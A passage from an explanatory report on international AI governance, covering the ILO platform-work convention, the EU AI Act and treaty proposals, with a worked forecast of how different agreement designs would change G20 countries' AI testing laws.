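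Published counts of the treaty's supporters are easy to misread. CAIDP reported in 2025 that 41 countries had endorsed it, but the Dutch list had about half that many states more than a year later. CAIDP probably reached its figure by adding the EU's 27 members to the 14 other states that had signed by March 2025.

The EU's ratification will probably change little within the EU. The treaty lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles to them through its existing AI Act. Norway also promised to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine said that it would take "other appropriate measures". When the treaty opened for signature, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen celebrated it with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported. The EU's detailed law came before the broad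 treaty, so the treaty can't be credited with the EU's rules.

The treaty could still matter in countries that have no AI law. A country that ratified it would have to report on what it had done, and campaigners could cite it in parliament or in court. But evidence of this could come only from states that had no AI law before they ratified the treaty.

### The ILO's rules on automated management

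On 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention No. 193, on people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers, drivers and online freelancers. Jeffrey Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a workers' rights organisation, recounts that an earlier expert meeting, in 2022, ended without conclusions after strong opposition from employers. But De Stefano (2026) reports in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the final vote was 406 to 8 in favour, with 36 abstentions. According to the National Law Review, the American and New Zealand governments voted against the convention, and the British and Indian governments abstained.

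Negotiators reached agreement on the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) partly by using loose terms. Ten of its articles call for governments to take "appropriate measures". Platform workers who are employees must receive at least the minimum wage, not counting tips, wherever a minimum exists. For the self-employed, governments need only "give consideration" to the same protection. Platforms commonly classify their workers as self-employed, so the minimum-wage requirement may cover only a minority of them unless courts or legislators reclassify the rest.

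The convention has the first binding international labour rules on management by algorithm. Under Article 13, which is fairly firm, governments must require platforms to tell people, before they start work, whether automated systems will monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work. Platforms must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions and access to jobs.

Article 15, on individual decisions, is looser. Suppose an app suspends a courier's account after several low ratings. The courier can ask for a written explanation if the decision is "significant", and for a review "as appropriate". Platforms must also have "appropriate human involvement", which the convention does not define. Vogt argues that the phrase can only mean a competent person with the authority to change the outcome. A platform might answer that an employee need only glance at the system's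 reasons and approve them.

If governments respond as they did to the Paris Principles, more of them will adopt the duty to inform workers than a strong right to human review. The analogy may not hold, because the ILO will supervise both articles and unions can press for the stronger reading. The ILO's Committee of Experts could also clarify the vague terms over time, as it did with the right to strike, though employers might dispute its readings again. De Stefano, who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, also favours broad readings that protect workers. Courts and governments have not yet said whether they agree.

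The convention takes effect 12 months after two members have ratified it, so it could not bind any country before June 2027. Governments can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they run into serious difficulties. The convention covers only platform work, so it would not protect a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software unless a platform had arranged the job. But other employers use similar tools too. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites an OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. Ninety per cent of the American managers, and on average 79 per cent of those in the European countries surveyed, worked for firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool.

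### The EU AI Act as a comparison

The EU AI Act is far more detailed than any of these texts, with 113 articles and 13 annexes. It is regional legislation rather than a treaty, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without ratification. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

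Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a Next Web report from that month. None of the international AI texts gives anyone comparable powers.

The Act's most detailed duties, those for high-risk systems, have been slower to take effect. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Industry had also lobbied for more time, as Goldstein and Martin's argument about exact terms would predict. The OECD's principles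 have no deadline, so they could not be delayed in this way.

Even if the Act changes how companies behave, its detail may not be the cause. The Act is also backed by regulators, courts and fines, and it covers a large market that foreign companies do not want to lose. The OECD's principles have none of these advantages. A fairer test of whether detailed wording matters would compare clauses within the Act, such as an exact duty to keep records and a looser duty to make a system appropriately robust, once regulators have enforced both for several years.

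### What it is too early to know

In December 2026, the oldest of these international texts was seven and a half years old and the newest was six months old. Countries were still passing new laws to implement the WHO's code on breast-milk substitutes four decades after it was adopted, so the current number of AI laws is a poor guide to the final number. It is also too early to tell whether the Commission's new powers will deter companies, or whether other governments will copy the Act's rules as readily as they shared its definition.

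Nobody yet knows whether any of the international texts has made AI safer or fairer. Waiting will not be enough to find out, because AI has no agreed measure comparable to cigarettes per adult, which tobacco researchers could track over 45 years. Company reports are a poor substitute. A UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation study found significant gaps in how companies govern AI (Media Rights Agenda, *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*, 2026), but one such study cannot show whether the gaps are shrinking.

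Some baselines would be easy to collect now. For example, before a country ratifies the ILO convention, its labour ministry could record how many suspended platform workers get a review by a person, and how many of them get their accounts back. It could then repeat the count a few years later and compare the results with figures from a country that had not ratified.

### A decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons

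On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

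The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. The convention's members can therefore agree on an exact ban in advance, at least for a weapon that few armies wanted. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because several armed forces already use or are developing systems with some autonomy. The members also decide by consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol when the experts present their text.

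## Forecasting the effect of an international AI agreement

Forecasters can easily confuse four questions about an AI agreement: whether governments will agree on a text, whether states will join it, whether their laws will change, and whether AI developers will behave differently. Agreement on a text is weak evidence that developers will change their behaviour. For example, every UNESCO member adopted the recommendation on AI ethics, but it has had no known effect on developers.

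A useful forecast covers one of these stages and names a date and an outcome that a stranger could check. For example:

> If governments adopt the agreement by 31 December 2028, how many of the 19 countries in the G20 will have a law in force on 31 December 2033 that requires developers to test frontier AI models for severe risks?

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The forecaster also has to decide in advance which laws count. China requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment, but the assessment mostly concerns forbidden content. Suppose a law counts only if it requires tests for dangers such as help with building weapons, and companies' voluntary promises don't count. France, Germany and Italy then already qualify, because the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them.

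Questions about whether countries join a treaty are easier to settle. *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, a play-money forecasting question about a proposed treaty, relies on the records of the treaty's official depositary, and a signature without ratification doesn't count.

To answer the G20 question, a forecaster first chooses past agreements that resemble the new one and works out how often states joined them and changed their laws. The forecaster then raises or lowers those rates to reflect the new agreement's design, including its exact duties, monitoring, enforcement, funding and outside pressure. Next, the forecaster adjusts for the problem the agreement addresses: how many states matter, how intense their rivalry is, how easily they can check on each other and how fast the technology changes. Finally, the forecaster subtracts the laws that countries would have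 passed anyway and gives a range.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. A coalition led by the United States and China would set two thresholds for the computing power that developers use to train a model. It would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Members could punish violations with sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary.

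The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a longer-term scheme called Plan A in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would keep developing AI under a shared limit, then pause for several years at about the level of the best human experts.

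Other initiatives contain far less detail. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures a day later. Its only request, quoted by the AI news publisher SmarterX, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement can make an agreement more likely, but it contains no limit or treaty text for legislators to copy.

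Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation on risk assessment, testing and the speed of development. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but he thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is narrower. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary and purely American.

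The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported plans for a channel to flag incidents that threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the presidents' September summit then ended without a formal AI agreement. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a serious incident or what should follow a warning (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

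### Will governments agree?

In June 2026, the combined prediction of users on the forecasting website Metaculus was a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* puts a higher probability on a looser outcome, a new body with at least three G7 members. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and *Forecasting AI Futures* contain forecasts from 2025.

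| Outcome | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% |
| At least three G7 countries take part in a new AI safety body | Before 2029 | 35% |
| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 2030 | 26% |
| | 2035 | 40% |
| The US and China are party to such a treaty | 2030 | 16–19% |
| | 2035 | 25–30% |

For 2030, forecasters put the chance of a signed treaty at 26 per cent and the chance of one that binds both countries at 16 per cent. The ratio is about 0.6, so they seem to expect that a signed treaty would fail to bind both countries about four times in ten. This estimate is rough, because different people may have answered the two questions.

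The 9 per cent figure could be too low now, since it predates the employees' statement and the September summit. It could be too high for a treaty with inspections, because a much weaker agreement to limit AI might satisfy the question. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) was also doubtful, writing in June that there was "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries.

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that found similar pessimism about AI governance as a whole. The survey drew 362 responses, mostly from North America. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected little coherence in the world's AI rules by 2035. The largest group thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement among many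 countries.

### Arms control or human rights?

Which past agreements a forecast is based on can affect it more than any later adjustment. Arms control resembles AI in that only a few states can build the most advanced systems, each fears another will secretly get ahead, and each would want limits it could check. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that cooperation is easier when rivals are few and have a large shared stake. The American and Soviet governments limited nuclear arms under those conditions, and the START treaties lasted for decades.

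But arms control is rare. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who checks how a data centre trains a model may also learn how to copy it. Unlike missiles, which governments own, most frontier models belong to private companies that earn money from them. The survival of the START treaties may also be too optimistic a comparison, since the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Astral Codex Ten's reckoning.

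Human rights treaties also resemble a testing duty in that each government has to regulate conduct inside its own borders, where other states see little, and success depends on courts, officials and campaigners at home. But a state might gain a military or commercial lead over its rivals if its developers skipped months of testing, while breaking a human rights treaty brings no obvious lead of either kind. In that respect a testing duty is closer to the ILO's 1919 convention on working hours, which the industrial powers hesitated to ratify until their competitors did.

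Yang (2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*) prefers a comparison with disease control. The comparison suits the planned incident channel, because both countries benefit from early warning, but it is less helpful for a limit on training, where one country might gain by cheating.

The best comparison for an AI agreement depends on the clause. Arms control is a better guide to whether rivals will accept a limit on development and whether that limit will last. For a duty to test models, the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably closer, since it requires members to pass national laws, covers an industry with many peaceful uses and has a list of chemicals that members can update.

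### A declaration and an inspection treaty

Suppose governments are considering two texts. One is a declaration that developers should assess the risks of their models, with no provision for monitoring. The other is a treaty that sets compute thresholds, makes developers test any model above them, and requires reports and inspections.

The 16 G20 countries without a qualifying law fall into three groups: the United States and China; Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea; and the other nine. Where an input below differs between groups, its values appear in that order.

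| Input | Declaration | Treaty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that already have the duty | 3 | 3 | Measured, from EU law |
| Chance of a law without the agreement | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.15 | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.15 | Guessed |
| Chance of joining | 0.7 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.3 | Inferred |
| Chance that joining brings a law where there would have been none | 0.05 | 0.6 | Inferred |
| Chance of adoption before 2029 | 0.8 | 0.09 | Guessed / taken from Metaculus |

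The forecast starts with a guess that the nine countries have a 0.45 chance of joining the treaty within five years, which falls between the slow ratification of labour conventions and the quick success of the Paris Agreement. Applying Bernauer and colleagues' 30 per cent reduction for numerical targets lowers this chance to roughly 0.3 (0.45 × 0.7).

The estimate of 0.6 for new laws under the treaty is a little below the Chemical Weapons Convention's 67 per cent, because legislators would have only five years to pass them. The estimate for the declaration is 0.05, because the Sustainable Development Goals and the optional clauses in the Paris Principles have weak records.

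The chance that a country would legislate without an agreement is the weakest input to the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This estimate helps somewhat, but a government could block one release or pass a general testing law without doing the other.

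In the four-factor formula, the last two factors are 1, because the question counts laws whether or not developers obey them. The factor for changes in law has two parts, the chance that a country would otherwise have no law and the chance that the agreement brings one. For the nine countries under the treaty:

Extra laws = 9 × 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.6 = 1.38

The same calculation gives 0.30 for the United States and China together and 1.08 for the middle group, so the treaty adds about 2.8 countries in all. The declaration adds only 0.5. On these inputs, 7.4 of the 19 countries would have a testing law by the end of 2033 without either agreement, including the three that have one now. That number would rise to about 10 with the treaty or 8 with the declaration.

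These figures hold only if a country's chance of joining is unrelated to its chance of legislating without an agreement. If countries already willing to legislate are quicker to join, as the selection effect suggests, both agreements would have a smaller effect than estimated.

Before governments have adopted either agreement, the declaration has the larger expected effect because it is more likely to be adopted. Multiplying each agreement's effect if adopted by its chance of adoption gives 0.4 extra countries for the declaration (0.5 × 0.8) and 0.25 for the treaty (2.8 × 0.09). The treaty's expected effect would be larger only if its chance of adoption were above about 15 per cent.

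### Which input matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one treaty input at a time. The results account for the chance that governments never adopt the treaty, so they start from 0.25.

| Input | Values tried | Extra countries expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.83 |
| Chance that the nine countries join | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Chance that joining brings a law | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
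| Laws that countries would pass anyway | Many to few | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Chance that the US and China join | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

The forecast depends most on the chance that governments adopt a treaty. Once they have adopted one, that chance is 1, and the forecast then depends most on whether the nine countries join and change their laws. Money could encourage countries to join, as it seems to have done for environmental treaties, and Plan A would offer other countries access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Outside pressure could get countries to change their laws, as FATF's list did. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal in the first place, because China won't accept one that leaves it permanently behind.

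The last row of the table is misleading, because other countries would probably be influenced by whether the two powers ratified. Suppose there is an even chance that both ratify or neither does. If both do, the middle group joins with probability 0.9 and the nine with 0.5, and the treaty adds 4.5 countries on average. If neither does, the probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.1, and it adds one on average. The overall average is still 2.8, but the result is less likely to be close to it. On these inputs, an 80 per cent range for an adopted treaty runs from zero to about six extra countries. The range should be wider, because most of the inputs are inferred or guessed.

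Counting countries also gives a law in Argentina the same weight as one in the United States, although most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A forecaster could instead count only those two countries and ask whether developers carry out proper tests. If a law achieves this with probability 0.7 under inspection and 0.3 without it, the adopted treaty adds 0.21 countries and the declaration 0.01. Even after allowing for the treaty's small chance of adoption, its expected effect is larger, at 0.019 countries compared with 0.008 for the declaration. Some companies already test their models voluntarily, so the change in conduct could be smaller under either text. The question also leaves out the treaty's limits on training, which could matter more than its testing duty.

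### A general duty with technical annexes

A third design would place a short, firm duty in the treaty itself, requiring each member to make developers test the most capable models for severe risks. Annexes would state which models the duty covers and which tests developers must run. A technical committee could propose changes, which would bind every member after six months unless a set number objected. The Montreal Protocol's timetable works similarly.

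This design has no inspectors, so the three groups might join with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, somewhat higher than for the inspection treaty. With less monitoring, joining might lead a country to pass a law with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6. These guesses give 2.9 extra countries if governments adopt the text. If the chance of adoption is 0.2, the expected number of extra countries is 0.6, the highest of the three designs.

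The design with annexes loses its lead over the declaration if the chance of adoption falls below about 14 per cent. The annexes could also fail if one power blocked every update, or if members feared that a committee dominated by rivals would add burdensome duties. But the design fits the evidence from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a faster annex procedure would have allowed novichok to be listed sooner.

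Annexes would not make a limit on training enforceable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes an AI agreement's rules from the institution that enforces them and from the technical means of checking compliance. A compute threshold can refer to the total calculations in a training run or to hardware speed, and inspectors must know which types of chip to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several treaty proposals and finds that all depend on tools that are not yet ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. A testing law needs none of these tools, so it could start sooner.

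### Treaties and the pace of AI

National governments can act on AI within days. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, two days after the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey. International agreements take far longer. Even the Montreal Protocol took effect almost four years after its parent convention was adopted.

Compute grows considerably between the drafting of a treaty and its entry into force. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. A company that can use a hundredth of a treaty's compute threshold today, and whose compute grows at the same pace, would reach the threshold in five years. A threshold that covered a few companies when diplomats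 chose it could therefore cover many by the time the treaty took effect. Better algorithms, however, let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, possibly below the threshold.

Growing compute can also weaken an agreement that is already working. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower, in which each can monitor the other and respond if it finds secret development. Installed compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated later could advance faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In the model's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Deterring faster cheating takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the burden of that monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause for one of the countries.

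Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. The pause can last 25.5 months if both countries carry out matched and verified safety research during it. Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than any of these.

The exact months depend on assumptions about payoffs and growth that Gan chose for illustration. The example has compute doubling every six months, which is faster than Epoch estimates, so the real timeline might be longer. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out the security risk of admitting a rival's inspectors. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the 1.5 per cent of chips it had hidden. The estimates probably differ partly because a cheat in Gan's model can use far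 more compute. A forecast of how long a pause would last therefore depends heavily on how much compute a country could hide.

### Signs that should change the forecast

A forecaster can update in proportion to how much more often a sign would appear if a treaty were coming than if it were not. In odds form:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if a treaty is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

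A 9 per cent chance is odds of about 0.1 to 1. If a sign is three times as likely to appear when a treaty is coming as when one is not, seeing it raises the odds to about 0.3 to 1, or a chance of about 23 per cent. That would be enough to put the inspection treaty ahead of the declaration in the G20 example.

A shared definition of a reportable AI incident might be a sign that a treaty is coming, because it would show that American and Chinese officials can agree on exact terms. A joint trial of chip monitoring in a working data centre would be another. IFP (2026), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Another round of talks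 with no agreed text should lower the forecast slightly, since talks are common whether or not a treaty is coming.

The location of the talks also matters. Within about six weeks in mid-2026, the G7 met in France, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and China prepared to host its own AI conference. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats these meetings as evidence that the two countries are growing further apart. If both decided to negotiate a text in one place, that would be more informative than any declaration from a meeting that one of them dominates.

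Public concern about AI is high but may not be enough to produce an agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. An older essay, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, argues that an ambitious agreement would first need great alarm among policy elites in at least one of the two countries. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to a change in what ministers and legislators want than to another poll of the public.

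A serious accident could produce that alarm. In Brandt and Segal's survey, more than 70 per cent of respondents thought one would make AI governance more coherent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50 per cent chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together these imply about a 31 per cent chance by 2035. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 53 per cent of respondents thought a war or other open conflict between the United States and China would make AI governance less coherent.

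New national laws should change forecasters' estimates of both how likely a treaty is to be adopted and how much it would add. If Congress passed an AI testing law, for example, American negotiators could more easily accept the same duty in a treaty, but the treaty would add less because US law would already require testing.

Changes to the draft may be the easiest sign to interpret. If negotiators replaced "shall require" with "may require, as appropriate" in the testing clause, a forecaster should lower the chance that joining leads a country to pass a law from 0.6 towards the declaration's 0.05. At 0.05, the treaty, if adopted, would lead about 0.2 more G20 countries to pass a law, instead of 2.8.
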